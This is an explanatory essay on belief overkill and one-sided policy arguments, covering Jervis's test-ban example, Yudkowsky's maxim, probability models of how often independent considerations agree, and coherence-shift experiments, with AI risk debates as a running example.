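# Belief overkill and one-sided argument packages in AI risk debates

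## What belief overkill is, and why policy debates should have two sides

Belief overkill is the tendency to believe that every consideration supports the option one already favours, even when the considerations are logically unrelated. A consideration is a claim that would count for or against a conclusion if it were true, and a counterconsideration is one that counts against the conclusion a person holds. The name "belief overkill" comes from Robert Jervis, an American political scientist who studied how governments misread one another. A related maxim, that policy debates should not appear one-sided, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI. Both ideas apply wherever a single verdict rests on many separate questions, as in the dispute over the risks of advanced AI and the Cold War dispute from which Jervis took his example.

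### The nuclear test ban

The nuclear powers carried out 528 tests in the atmosphere, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*, and the fallout left traces in mothers' milk and children's teeth. American campaigners demanded a halt from the late 1950s, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop atmospheric testing. Jervis described the two sides of the debate over a ban in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), and the psychologist Jonathan Baron quotes the passage in *Belief-Overkill in Political Judgments* (2009). People who favoured a ban believed that testing seriously endangered health, would not bring major improvements in weapons and raised international tension. People who opposed it usually believed the opposite on all three points.

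Jervis saw no reason why these beliefs should go together. The harm that fallout does to a child's bones depends on physics and biology, and the value of one more test depends on how much weapons designers still have to learn. Somebody who discovers that fallout is worse than she thought has learned nothing about warheads. A link between military value and tension is easier to imagine, but both camps believed the opposite of what it implies. Tests that produced much better weapons would presumably alarm the other side more, so a person who saw little military gain should, if anything, have expected less tension. Fear of fallout is a reason to support a ban, so supporters naturally feared it more than opponents did, but that doesn't explain why a person's view on fallout predicted her view on warheads.

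The physicist Edward Teller, who had championed the hydrogen bomb, and the chemist Linus Pauling debated nuclear testing on San Francisco public television on 20 February 1958. Teller had already written, with Albert Latter, that small doses of radiation might conceivably be helpful and that worldwide fallout was as dangerous as being an ounce overweight. According to Arms Control Wonk, he argued in the debate that nobody had proved the danger, and that any danger was small compared with that of nuclear war, which testing helped to deter. The deterrence argument would have been enough on its own, because it works even if fallout kills people, so long as it kills far fewer than a war would. Yet when Teller conceded that testing might cause genetic damage, he added that evolution would be impossible without some change, which comes close to counting the damage as a benefit. Medical science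 later supported Pauling's view of the health effects.

The philosopher Sidney Hook sided with Teller but counted the effects on health among "the tragic costs of freedom". He acknowledged a consideration against his own conclusion, so the pattern that Jervis described was common but not universal.

Baron also cites Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross's 1983 work on attitudes to capital punishment. People who think execution is inherently immoral also think it does not deter crime, while people who think it is morally justified as retribution think it does. This is, if anything, odder than the test ban example, because people cannot work out from a moral principle whether execution reduces murder.

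### More reasons than the conclusion needs

Jervis returned to the subject thirty years later in *Understanding Beliefs* (2006), an article in *Political Psychology*, where he discussed the difficulty scholars have in telling which of a person's beliefs led him to act. People often give more arguments than their conclusion needs, which Jervis calls either "excess reasons" or "belief overkill." If a minister gives five grounds for a war and any one of them would suffice, a historian cannot isolate the ground that moved him by asking what he would have done without it, because the other four would have led him to the same decision. Jervis thinks the reasons people give are often sincere, but that they are also stories people tell themselves, since they cannot inspect much of their own thinking.

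To explain why people want more reasons than they need, Jervis starts from *Opinions and Personality*, a 1950s book by M. Brewster Smith, Jerome Bruner and Robert White. They proposed that opinions help people to understand the world and also to live with themselves and others. In *Understanding Beliefs*, Jervis argues that excess reasons come from the conflict between appraising reality and serving these psychological, social and political functions. He traces the apparently opposite habit of making contradictory claims to the same conflict.

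Jervis's other writings illustrate these functions. *The Limits of Intelligence*, in The Wilson Quarterly, summarises his view that a president needs the intelligence agencies' backing to sell a policy to the public and, to sleep at night, needs to believe that one policy is clearly preferable. The American agencies doubted that Saddam Hussein was collaborating with al-Qaeda, and they also doubted that a stable Iraq could emerge after an invasion. These doubts were unrelated, but a president who meant to invade had the same motive for dismissing both.

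Jervis offers himself as a possible example of the social function. In *Psychology and Security* he recalls that Democrats in the 1950s attacked the Eisenhower administration both for missing chances to negotiate and for neglecting American military strength. He later found both charges questionable, and wondered whether a desire to join fellow Democrats in finding as many grounds as possible to criticise the Republicans had shaped his own early views. The two charges are also slightly in tension, so the episode may illustrate inconsistency as well as excess.

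Baron describes one way the surplus could build up. A voter opposes abortion and likes a candidate who opposes it too, but the candidate also wants to raise taxes. To avoid the inconsistency, she looks for reasons to raise taxes and finds some. She then gives these reasons as much weight as if she had searched both sides evenly. Each reason may be sound on its own, but her search was one-sided. This is an example of what psychologists call myside bias, the tendency to search for and weigh evidence in favour of the view one already holds. Baron offers this as one of several possible explanations and does not try to decide between them.

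A person with too many reasons may still be right. In *Understanding Beliefs*, Jervis warns against tying faulty reasoning to false beliefs, because people sometimes adopt correct beliefs to smooth their relations with others, and beliefs supported by a good deal of evidence often turn out to be mistaken.

### Yudkowsky's essay

Yudkowsky set out his maxim in the 2007 essay *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided*, now in the online collection Read the Sequences. The essay begins with the economist Robin Hanson's proposal for shops that could sell products the state has banned. Yudkowsky grants that there are excellent arguments for the shops, including individual liberty, officials' career incentive to prohibit everything, and the fact that legislators are as biased as anybody else. He then predicts that some poor, honest and not very educated mother of five will go into one of these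 shops, buy a sulfuric acid drink for her arthritis and die. He meant this as an observation of fact, and he asks why some people took it for an argument in favour of regulation. They were partly right, because a death that the shops would cause counts against them even for someone who supports them, but they were wrong to suppose that only an opponent of the shops would mention it.

Yudkowsky goes on to separate questions of fact from questions of policy. Whether life on Earth arose by natural selection is a question of fact, with one true answer, and the evidence should lean heavily towards that answer. This follows from what makes evidence strong. On the Bayesian account, which treats learning as the revision of probabilities, an observation E supports a hypothesis H to the degree that the following ratio exceeds 1:

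P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The top line is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, and the bottom line is its probability if the hypothesis is false. If the ratio is 20, the observation has at most a one in twenty chance of appearing when the hypothesis is false, so strong evidence for a false hypothesis is rare. If the ratio is 1.5, that chance can be as high as two in three, which is why weak evidence for a false hypothesis is common. On a settled question like natural selection, the strong evidence has accumulated on one side. On a question that is still open, even someone with the right answer should expect to find some evidence against it.

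An action differs from a fact because it has many consequences, and a verdict on the action has to add them up. Let v₁, v₂, …, vₙ stand for the values of the consequences, positive for good ones and negative for bad ones. The action beats doing nothing when

v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ > 0

and this condition leaves room for any number of negative terms. Nothing in the world makes the liberty of shoppers, the conduct of officials and the death of the mother all fall on the same side of the ledger. In a wiki entry with the same title as the essay, Zack_M_Davis, Vladimir_Nesov and PeerInfinity give a further reason to expect costs, which is that pursuing one value to the full means giving up some of another. Each consequence taken singly is still a question of fact, though. Friends and enemies of the shops ought to give the same answer about whether the mother would die.

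People often do not admit that their preferred policy has costs, and Yudkowsky blames the habit of treating arguments as soldiers. Once people have joined a side, conceding a cost of their own policy feels like betraying an ally. He describes two ways they escape this discomfort. They may change their view of the facts, helped by the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a thing's risks and benefits by how much one likes it overall. Or they may change their morality and deny that the outcome was unfair. Some libertarians might say that a customer who ignores a clear warning label deserves what happens to her. Some supporters of regulation say that regulators can learn to choose rationally and in the consumer's interest. Either claim, if true, would leave its side with a policy that had no drawbacks.

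Yudkowsky's idea of a tough-minded answer is to admit that death by acid is horrible, that the woman did not deserve it, and that the shops will stay open anyway because a cost-benefit calculation favours it. He could not imagine a politician saying this. President Kennedy came fairly close in 1962. When he announced new American nuclear tests, Time's *The Atom* reported, he called it deeply regrettable that they might put even one more person's health at risk.

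In the essay, Yudkowsky also criticises people who think it wise to split every difference evenly between the two positions that get the most airtime. A policy may have lopsided costs or benefits, and if costs and benefits always balanced, nobody could decide anything. He objects that people who deny all the costs of a policy they favour, or all the benefits of one they oppose, greatly overestimate how lopsided the balance is.

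The exaggeration can lead people to reject better policies. Suppose a policy has benefits worth 100 and drawbacks worth 60 on an invented scale. A supporter who denies the drawbacks is still right that the policy beats doing nothing. But she will reject a milder version with benefits of 70 and drawbacks of 10, though its net value is 60 and her own policy's is 40. She will also see no point in spending money on, for instance, better warning labels to reduce a drawback she doesn't believe in.

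### One-sided views, one-sided cases and lopsided policies

It is easy to confuse what a person believes, what she says in public and how good the policy is. A person's view is one-sided when every consideration on her list seems to her to support the same conclusion, which can be called unanimity. Belief overkill is one way to reach unanimity, in which she settles on the conclusion first and then comes to believe the reasons that support it. Unanimity can also arise for a good reason, when several considerations agree because of a common cause, meaning a single underlying fact or belief.

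Presenting a one-sided case means leaving out the considerations against it. Lawyers do this routinely, and nobody infers that they have forgotten the other side's evidence. A one-sided case can also be entirely true. In the 1950s, a supporter of nuclear testing could point out that fallout added little to the radiation people received from other sources, while an opponent could point out that even a little extra radiation would kill many people when spread over all of humanity. Both statements may be true if harm rises in proportion to dose, but each advocate has a reason to mention only one. A published argument is therefore a poor guide to what its author privately concedes. Teller's remarks about fallout, for example, don't show whether he had convinced himself that there was no danger or was campaigning. Baron could set most such motives aside in his experiment because his subjects judged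 imaginary candidates and had nobody to persuade.

One-sided cases may not even be very persuasive. In simple Bayesian models of argument, each further piece of supporting evidence should make a listener more confident. *The lady doth protest too much!*, by Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues, investigates the rival prediction that listeners may grow suspicious of a speaker who gives more reasons than seem necessary, because they infer that she expected somebody to disagree.

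A policy is lopsided if its benefits far outweigh its drawbacks, or the reverse, regardless of how anybody argues for it. Hook evidently thought that the balance favoured testing, but he said openly that testing would hurt people. A person can also be right that a policy is lopsided and still hold a one-sided view of it, for example by supporting seat belts while insisting that no belt has ever trapped a passenger. It is therefore hasty to infer belief overkill from a one-sided article, or to infer from an author's real belief overkill that the policy's benefits and drawbacks are closely balanced.

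### AI optimists and pessimists

AI pessimists think that advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe without major changes of course, while AI optimists think such a catastrophe is unlikely and expect AI's benefits to outweigh its harms. Many people fit neither description. The two camps disagree about how soon AI systems will outdo people at most intellectual work, and whether the change will be gradual enough for society to correct its mistakes. They disagree about how hard alignment is, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and whether tests would reveal a failure before the system was in wide use. They also disagree about whether people could stop a system with the wrong goals, whether rival companies and governments would slow down for the sake of safety, and how much medical progress and prosperity would be lost to a delay. Whether a catastrophe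 will happen is an open question of fact. Pausing AI development, regulating it and speeding it up are policy choices, and a pause that prevented a disaster could still leave some patients without a cure. People's forecasts don't determine which policy they support. A pessimist may oppose a pause because she thinks less careful developers would take the lead, and an optimist may support strict regulation because he thinks it would have few drawbacks.

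## How often independent considerations should all agree

Unanimity is suspicious only if people who weigh each consideration fairly would seldom arrive at it. In a simple model, each of ten considerations is a toss of a fair coin, with heads for the policy and tails against it. The chance of ten heads is 1 in 1,024, and the chance of ten tails is the same, so a fair assessor would get a unanimous list about once in 512 attempts. The split would be five to five or six to four about two times in three, and nine to one only about once in 51.

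Independent considerations all point the same way much more often when there are fewer of them. Jervis's test ban example had three, and three coin flips all match one time in four, so a single opponent of testing who thought all three supported their side would give little reason for suspicion. Unanimity in both camps is harder to explain, because shared evidence might lead many people to the same one-sided list but is less likely to lead two groups to opposite ones.

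### Considerations that are related

Considerations on one subject are seldom as unrelated as coin tosses. A better model gives each consideration a weight Xᵢ, which is a normal variable with mean zero, and looks only at whether the weight falls above zero (for the policy) or below it (against). Suppose that every pair of weights correlates at 0.5. The chance that all n fall on the same side is then 2/(n + 1), and the proof takes two lines:

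Let Z₀, Z₁, …, Zₙ be independent standard normal variables, and let Xᵢ = (Zᵢ − Z₀)/√2, so that each pair of Xs correlates at 0.5.

The Xs are all positive when Z₀ is the smallest of the n + 1 variables and all negative when it is the largest. Each case has probability 1/(n + 1).

Z₀ is the part that the considerations share, and it accounts for half the variation in each.

| Number of considerations | Chance of unanimity if independent | Chance if every pair correlates at 0.5 |
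|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 10% |

A correlation of 0.5 modestly raises the chance that any two considerations point the same way, from one in two to two in three, but it makes unanimity among ten considerations 93 times as likely. Numerical integration puts the chance that all ten agree at about 4% for a correlation of 0.2 and 46% for 0.8.

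The charge of belief overkill therefore depends heavily on how correlated the considerations are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in ten picks a conclusion first and then always lists ten considerations that all support it, while the other nine judge each consideration fairly. If the considerations are independent, a unanimous list raises the probability that someone picked the conclusion first from 10% to 98%. If they correlate at 0.5, the same list raises it only to 38%. A critic who calls a unanimous list suspicious has to defend an estimate of the correlation, and people rarely offer one.

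It is also easy to count one consideration several times. An opponent of a new road who lists noise, fumes, danger to children and difficulty in crossing has listed four effects of one cause, heavier traffic. If a list of ten considerations comes down to four independent questions, each equally likely to favor either side, a fair assessor will find all ten on the same side one time in eight.

### Counterconsiderations to a very good policy

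Someone with a unanimous list might reply that her policy is simply very good. To test this reply, the model needs the sizes of the weights as well as their signs. Take ten independent standard normal weights. Their sum has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2. Suppose that the sum turns out to be k standard deviations above zero, which is k√10. Given that total, each weight has a mean of k/√10. Its variance falls from 1 to 9/10, because knowing the total removes a tenth of the uncertainty about each weight. The probability that a given weight is negative is then

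Φ(−(k/√10) / √(9/10)) = Φ(−k/3)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| k | Average number of counterconsiderations | Expected benefits to expected drawbacks | Chance of no counterconsideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 of 10 | 2.3 to 1 | at most 1% |
| 2 | 2.5 of 10 | 5.4 to 1 | at most 5% |
| 3 | 1.6 of 10 | 13 to 1 | at most 18% |

The last column gives upper limits because, for a fixed total, giving one consideration more weight leaves less for the others. A policy with a total of three standard deviations or more would arise by chance less than once in 700 draws, and its benefits would typically be about thirteen times its drawbacks. Even so, a policy at k = 3 would have at least one real counterconsideration more than 80% of the time. If the model's assumptions hold, a policy's quality is therefore a poor explanation for a list of considerations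 that all favor it.

The model's most important assumption is that the considerations are independent. If every pair of the ten weights correlates at 0.5, there are on average 1.3 counterconsiderations when the total is one standard deviation above zero, and 0.14 when it is two standard deviations above. The model also assumes that the weights are of similar typical size. If one consideration is much larger than the rest, it largely determines the total, and each of the other nine is about equally likely to favor either side.

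Extreme weights are very rare in a normal distribution, but many real consequences are not distributed that way. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2024) cites *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, a textbook by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, on how sums of independent variables become large. If the variables are thin-tailed, as normal ones are, a large sum usually comes from many terms that are somewhat above average, whereas if they are heavy-tailed, it usually comes from one enormous term and the others are unremarkable. A policy that is excellent because it prevents one catastrophe would then have four or five counterconsiderations among its other nine consequences, which is more than the normal model gives.

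The assumption that the weights average zero is harmless. Policies that reach a legislature have presumably survived some scrutiny, so their weights may average more than zero. Raising all ten weights by the same amount makes large totals more common, but a policy with a given total has as many counterconsiderations as before.

### Evidence for a fact and consequences of a policy

The correlations in these models usually come from a common cause. If life evolved by natural selection, that one process produced the fossils of extinct species, the shared genetic code and the finches whose beaks suit different foods. Someone who has seen the fossils therefore has reason to expect that the finches will fit the theory too. A sceptic who complained that the evidence for evolution was too uniform would be mistakenly treating the effects of a single cause as independent.

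Elena Castellani, in *Convergence strategies for theory assessment*, discusses Jean Perrin's celebrated argument for the existence of atoms. Perrin relied on thirteen different procedures for finding Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, and all thirteen gave the same result. The philosopher Wesley Salmon read this as a common cause argument: if molecules exist, each procedure is counting the same things, and if they don't, it is hard to see why the thirteen numbers should coincide. Other philosophers describe Perrin's reasoning differently, and Castellani notes a lively dispute about what it means for such procedures to be independent. On Salmon's reading, the procedures need to be prone to different errors, but their results don't need to be independent like coin tosses, since they would then agree only by chance.

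Pieces of evidence about a fact don't always agree. If each of ten pieces has a 99% chance of pointing to the truth, and their errors are independent, all ten will agree about 90% of the time. If each has a 90% chance, all ten will agree about 35% of the time, and if each has a 60% chance, less than 1% of the time.

The consequences of a policy also have a common cause, the policy itself, but that doesn't make them all good. If a state legalises cannabis, it arrests fewer people, spends less on prisons and collects more tax. More people will enjoy the drug, and more may drive under its influence. Larger tax revenue than expected is no reason to expect fewer road deaths, and may be a reason to expect more, since heavier use would raise both. Here a common cause increases a benefit and a drawback together, so the considerations are less likely to agree than if they were independent. A common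 cause therefore helps to defend a unanimous list only if it pushes every item towards the same verdict. An expectation of very rapid AI progress, for example, could raise a person's estimates of both the dangers and the benefits.

### Explanations with many causes

The philosopher Stefan Schubert extended Yudkowsky's maxim from policies to historical explanations. His main example was Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, which gives eight reasons why farming first arose in the Fertile Crescent. They include abundant plants with large seeds, a high proportion of annual plants, many large domesticable mammals, and relatively poor returns from hunting and gathering. Schubert counted all eight factors in the region's favor and thought that nowhere outside Eurasia did better than about five for and three against.

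Natural selection caused the fossils, but the rise of farming did not cause the mammals or the large seeds to be there. Schubert therefore saw no reason why all eight factors should favour one region, and he noted that a historian with confirmation bias would produce exactly this kind of list. He accepted that some of the factors probably depend on one another. But anyone who says they all do must name the common cause and explain why it helped farming in eight ways and hindered it in none. Schubert still thought Diamond's theory was basically right.

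If the factors were coin tosses, a region chosen in advance would have all eight advantages one time in 256. But Diamond wrote about his region because farming started there, and the place where farming starts first is likely to have unusual advantages. Among eight candidate regions, the chance that at least one has all eight advantages is about 3%. That is still small, but it is about eight times the original figure, so the agreement is much weaker evidence of bias.

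Some readers defended Diamond by arguing that an explanation normally lists what brought an event about. A historian explaining why Athens beat Sparta in some battle would mention the Athenian navy but might leave out the Spartan army. Schubert answered that a good explanation of global warming mentions global dimming, the cooling effect of particles in the air, because it lets readers infer that the warming forces are stronger than the net rise in temperature suggests. He also recalled the 2012 Premier League season, when Manchester City took the title from Manchester United on goal difference with a goal in the 94th minute of the last match. A Swedish pundit then gave four or five reasons why City were the better team. Schubert wondered why City hadn't finished twenty points ahead if they were better in so many ways.

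A later reply to Schubert objects to Diamond's list for a different reason, arguing that eight independent factors cannot all have mattered much. It accepts that a one-sided list can be true. Anyone can make one by gathering facts that preceded an event and keeping those that contributed to it, as long as nobody calls the list complete.

The reply relies on what Tosh, Greengard and colleagues (2021), in *The piranha problem*, call piranha theorems. The name comes from the idea that someone who puts many piranhas in one tank will soon have fewer of them. Let X₁, …, Xₚ be factors that do not correlate with one another, and let y be the outcome. Then

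corr(X₁, y)² + … + corr(Xₚ, y)² ≤ 1

because each squared correlation is the share of the variation in the outcome that one factor accounts for, and the shares cannot add up to more than the whole. If the p factors are equally strong, none can correlate with the outcome at more than 1/√p. For eight factors the limit is 0.35, which is an eighth of the variation each. A similar theorem applies to information. Picking out one of eight equally likely regions takes three bits, so eight independent factors can supply at most 0.375 bits each on average. Stronger factors have to overlap: if each of the eight correlated with the outcome at 0.7, their correlations with one another would have to average at least 0.42, ignoring signs.

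Tosh and colleagues had social psychology in mind. In a 1996 experiment, students who had unscrambled sentences containing words associated with old age walked 13% more slowly afterwards. Other researchers failed to replicate the result, but suppose it were true, and that a hundred other unnoticed influences had effects of the same size. If each were present or absent at random, a person's walking speed would routinely be multiplied or divided by 1.8. Walking speeds don't vary that much, so either most of the effects are much smaller, perhaps with a few large ones, or there are far fewer of them, or they interfere with one another. In the published version, Tosh and colleagues add that several of the supposed influences may be measures of the same thing.

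The reply to Schubert favours the idea that a few causes are large and the rest tiny. Eight causes of about the same size would be an odd coincidence, so one or two of Diamond's factors probably accounted for most of the effect, and some of the others may have done nothing or even hindered farming slightly. This is plausible, but it does not follow from the theorems, which rule out eight strong independent causes but do not restrict the direction of each cause. Eight independent factors could each correlate with the outcome at 0.35 and all favour the Fertile Crescent. The rarity of a list with no opposing causes comes from the coin-toss arithmetic. Tosh and colleagues also caution that nobody can apply their theorems directly to data without first modelling the possible causes and outcomes in a field.

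*The piranha and the polypill* (2025) gives a case where many strong causes work together. The polypill combines low doses of several drugs, including three for blood pressure and one for cholesterol, for nearly everyone above a certain age. If four treatments each cut the risk of a heart attack by 20%, a risk of 2% falls to 1.6%, then to 1.28%, 1.02% and 0.82%. Each treatment removes less risk in absolute terms than the one before, but together they remove more than half of it. This is consistent with the theorems, which concern variation that exists in a population, because the polypill causes no variation where nobody takes it. The paper points out that the piranha argument starts from the assumption that many interventions cannot have a large total effect, and does not prove it.

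The polypill's ingredients all reduce heart attacks because doctors chose them for that purpose. People who design a policy can likewise choose only measures that serve its main aim. This is a legitimate reason for considerations with no natural connection to agree, but it applies only to the aim the designers had in mind. Some versions of the polypill include aspirin, which makes heart attacks less likely but bleeding more likely, and experts keep changing their minds about whether it does more good than harm.

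The limits on strong causes also allow an exception for causes that would each be enough alone. Imagine a plan to build a nuclear power station in the San Francisco Bay Area, and suppose that there are five independent obstacles, each with a 70% chance of arising and each able to delay the plan by five years. The chance that at least one of them arises is

1 − 0.3⁵ = 99.8%

so someone could forecast a delay with great confidence and offer five reasons for it, all pointing the same way. She doesn't need to claim that all five obstacles will arise, and any one of them can account for the delay. What she does need to check is that the obstacles are separate, and that nothing on the other side, such as an emergency law, could remove them all at once.

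### Suspicious convergence

People often claim that their favoured option is the best available by several standards, which is stronger than claiming that each standard counts in its favour. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes about effective altruism (the attempt to do as much good as possible with limited resources), calls this "suspicious convergence". In his example, Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says that she mainly wants to improve human welfare, Oliver says that giving to the opera is best for that too.

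If the two standards are unrelated and there are a hundred charities, the best one for the arts has a 1 in 100 chance of also being the best for welfare, but an even chance of being above average for welfare. Lewis accepts that most pairs of standards correlate to some extent, which he calls weak convergence. If the scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5, the top charity for the arts will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above average for the arts. Its expected score for welfare is half of that, or 1.25, which would rank it about eleventh of the hundred. Oliver could reasonably expect his charity to do well by Eleanor's standard, but he would need separate evidence to say that it came first.

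Lewis's earlier essay, *Why the tails come apart* (2015), describes the same pattern outside charity. Height helps in basketball, and the average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but thousands of taller American men do not play in the league. Extreme height rarely comes with equally extreme skill, because skill also depends on many other things. Trade-offs can make two extremes even less likely to occur together. Fit people tend to be better than unfit people at both running and throwing, but an elite runner trains for running at the expense of throwing.

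Lewis identifies three things that make it less surprising when one option is best by two standards. The first is a short list of options. If the only choices were giving to the opera and punching people in the face, giving to the opera would win by almost any standard. The second is a strong correlation between the standards, which is why it is unsurprising when the fastest runner over 100 metres also wins over 200. The third is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which one option can be so far ahead of the rest that it wins by both standards despite the noise.

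Lewis is especially wary when a person adopts a new standard but keeps the same choice. For example, someone who has long worked on global poverty becomes convinced that the far future matters most, then concludes that working on global poverty is the best way to help the far future. Lewis observes that people who argue this way tend to stop early. They object that direct work on the far future is speculative, but they don't show that the effects of poverty relief on the far future are any less so. He admits to having made such arguments himself. He also accepts that Oliver might be biased and still be right, which is one reason he thinks Eleanor should usually keep talking to him.

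Vegan diets are a harder case. Lewis is suspicious of the claim that they are best for animals, the environment, health and taste. He finds it much more credible that they are better in most of these ways but worse for taste. One reader suggested a common cause for part of the list. Animals evolved to survive, not to be food, so they spend much of the energy in their feed on moving and thinking. This would explain why meat takes more land and water, causes more emissions and involves suffering, but it gives no reason to think that vegan food is healthier or tastes better. A common cause can justify agreement among some of a person's considerations while the rest still need separate support.

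### The policies people debate and the considerations they list

Countless possible policies have no serious arguments in their favor, so nobody needs to debate them. A policy that is better on every count has probably become law already, at least where no powerful group stood to lose by it. The policies people still argue about mostly fall between these extremes, so they are not a representative sample of all possible policies.

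This selection can make considerations conflict even if they were originally independent. Suppose policies differ only in safety and cost, and the two are unrelated. Half of all policies would then do well on both or badly on both. If governments promptly adopt the first kind and drop the second, every policy left to debate will involve a trade-off. Real governments are less thorough, but any tendency to do this makes unanimity rarer among debated policies than the coin-toss model implies. Yudkowsky's maxim therefore applies more strongly to policies still under debate than to policies in general. The inference fails where a debate continues for some other reason, such as one side having money at stake or not having heard the evidence.

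People also select which considerations to write down, and this is often an innocent explanation for a one-sided list. A person who lists her reasons will usually leave out the minor ones, whichever side they favour. In the model of normal weights, a policy at k = 2 has an average of 2.5 counterconsiderations among its ten. If she lists only the weights larger than one standard deviation, she will list an average of 3.5 considerations in favour and 0.4 against. She will list none against in up to 65% of cases, compared with at most 5% for a complete list. A short unanimous list is thus weak evidence of belief overkill. Naming a drawback she omitted and asking whether she thinks it is real would be more informative.

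## Experiments on how people bring their reasons into line

Readers can rarely tell from a list of reasons whether the reasons came before the conclusion. Psychologists can test this by asking people about each consideration separately, giving them a decision to make, and then asking again. Their experiments suggest that once a person starts to lean towards one option, perhaps because of a single reason, her judgments of the other considerations move towards that option too. Psychologists call this a coherence shift. She then seems to count the altered judgments as separate support for her choice, and becomes more confident than her original judgments would justify.

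### A libel case

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked students in Los Angeles to judge an invented lawsuit. Quest, a software company, went bankrupt after an investor called Jack Smith posted a gloomy message about it on an electronic bulletin board, and it sued him for libel. The two sides disputed six points:

- whether the message was well founded
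- whether the message or bad management ruined Quest
- whether Smith acted out of spite
- whether he broke a company regulation
- whether the law should regulate speech on the internet
- whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't

Before the students heard of Quest, they answered questions on the same six points, each set in an unrelated story or posed as a general question of policy. They rated their agreement from −5 to 5.

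In the main analysis of the first experiment, 26 students found for Quest and 22 for Smith. With positive scores favouring Quest, the two groups started close together, at 0.37 and −0.20, but after the verdict they stood at 1.42 and −1.56. Ratings of all six points had moved in the direction of the verdict. Of the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict, only 2 were clearly positive beforehand, compared with 20 afterwards. The two analogies changed most. At first, students who thought the internet resembled a newspaper were, if anything, slightly more likely to think it resembled a telephone system too, but by the end the correlation between the two ratings was −0.65. Although the students split almost evenly, three quarters chose one of the top two levels on a five-level confidence scale.

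People might reach a verdict first and adjust their other opinions later to justify it. To test this, Holyoak and Simon told 30 of the students to wait for another judge's ruling in a related case. While they waited, these students said which way they were leaning and then rated the six points again. Their ratings had already shifted about as far as they ever would. Six of the 30 later changed sides, so a leaning was not always a firm decision. But the students stated their leaning just before they rated the points, so the result doesn't show that judgments shift without a leaning.

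The leaning may have started from a single opinion. At the outset, students who later found for Quest tended to agree that the law should regulate communication on the internet, while those who later found for Smith tended to disagree. None of their other early answers predicted the verdict. A view on regulation is a fair reason to favour one side in a libel case, but it has no bearing on whether bad management ruined Quest.

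Holyoak and Simon use a network model to explain how one opinion influences the rest. Every argument and verdict has a level of acceptance. An argument and the verdict it supports raise each other's level, while rival arguments lower each other's, as do rival verdicts. They simulated a judge who began with weak, mixed opinions, with a doubt about regulating the internet slightly stronger than the others. After fifty rounds of adjustment, the judge accepted every argument for Smith and rejected every argument for Quest. The simulation shows that this mechanism could produce the pattern, though others might too.

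A further experiment tested how changing one consideration affected the others. Half of 64 students read that Smith had a record of constructive criticism, and the other half read that he had a record of harming and libelling companies. Of those who read about the harm and libel, 78% found for Quest, compared with 28% of the others. The groups' average scores on the disputed points, excluding Smith's motive, were nearly equal before the case but 0.93 and −0.71 afterwards.

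Simon (2004) describes this result as a shift in all the other inferences, including some unrelated to the changed one. Only three of these shifts were clear, however. Students who read about the bad Smith were more inclined to think that his message was unfounded, that it had ruined Quest and that he had broken the regulation. Their opinions on internet speech and the newspaper analogy moved the same way, but by amounts that could be due to chance. A rational judge might also believe a known manipulator less on questions of fact, which would explain the three clear shifts. Holyoak and Simon tested that explanation statistically and found that it fitted the data worse than their own. But they fitted models with eleven variables to data from only 64 students, so this comparison doesn't settle the matter.

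About half an hour after their first ratings, the students tried to recall them, and both groups remembered ratings closer to their verdict than the ones they had given. Those who found for Quest had originally averaged −0.10 but remembered 0.16, while those who found for Smith had averaged −0.34 but remembered −0.81. This helps explain the last step of the process, because someone who thinks she always found the newspaper analogy convincing has no reason to discount it as a by-product of her verdict.

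Later work has repeated the basic finding. Holyoak and Simon found similar shifts in 19 students who waited a week between the first questions and the case. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports several more studies with a complex legal case. The shifts stayed much the same when the experimenters altered the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof, and when participants changed their minds about the verdict, their view of the facts changed too. A separate group, Glöckner, Betsch and Schindler (2009), looked for the same effect outside the law. *Coherence Shifts in Probabilistic Inference Tasks* describes their studies, in which people draw a conclusion from several cues of differing reliability. In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, Simon and Read propose that coherence explains a sizable number of known biases.

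### Moral judgments and beliefs about consequences

In May 2015 the Nebraska legislature overrode its governor's veto and abolished the death penalty. Supporters of abolition said that execution was immoral and failed to deter crime. The governor, Pete Ricketts, replied that the death penalty was compatible with Catholic teaching and public safety. *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, opens with this dispute because each side thought that both morality and the facts supported its position.

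In *What Dilemma?*, Liu and Ditto (2013) surveyed more than 1,500 people about capital punishment, stem cell research on embryos, harsh interrogation, and teaching high school students about condoms. Participants first said how right or wrong each policy was, regardless of its results. They then estimated its costs and benefits, such as how well executions deter murder and how often courts convict the innocent. On all four issues, the more immoral people thought a policy was, the more harm and the less good they expected from it. The same pattern appeared in an imaginary case of pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley and save several lives. People who thought it was wrong to push him also thought he was less likely to stop the trolley and would suffer more.

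These correlations can arise without bias, since many people may think a policy wrong because they expect it to do harm, even when a survey asks them to ignore its results. As *Decisions in moral dilemmas* points out, someone who cares only about consequences could refuse to push the man because she doubts his body would stop the trolley.

Liu and Ditto therefore ran an experiment to try to change only people's moral judgment. Participants gave their views on capital punishment and then read an essay arguing that it was inherently right or inherently wrong, without mentioning deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other harm or benefit. The essays changed readers' moral opinions, and those who came to think execution more immoral also came to think that it prevented less crime and killed more innocent people. A rational reader could justify changing her factual beliefs somewhat, perhaps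 by deciding that opponents of execution were wiser than she had thought and probably right about deterrence too. But that inference is roundabout, and a moral argument contains no evidence about the murder rate.

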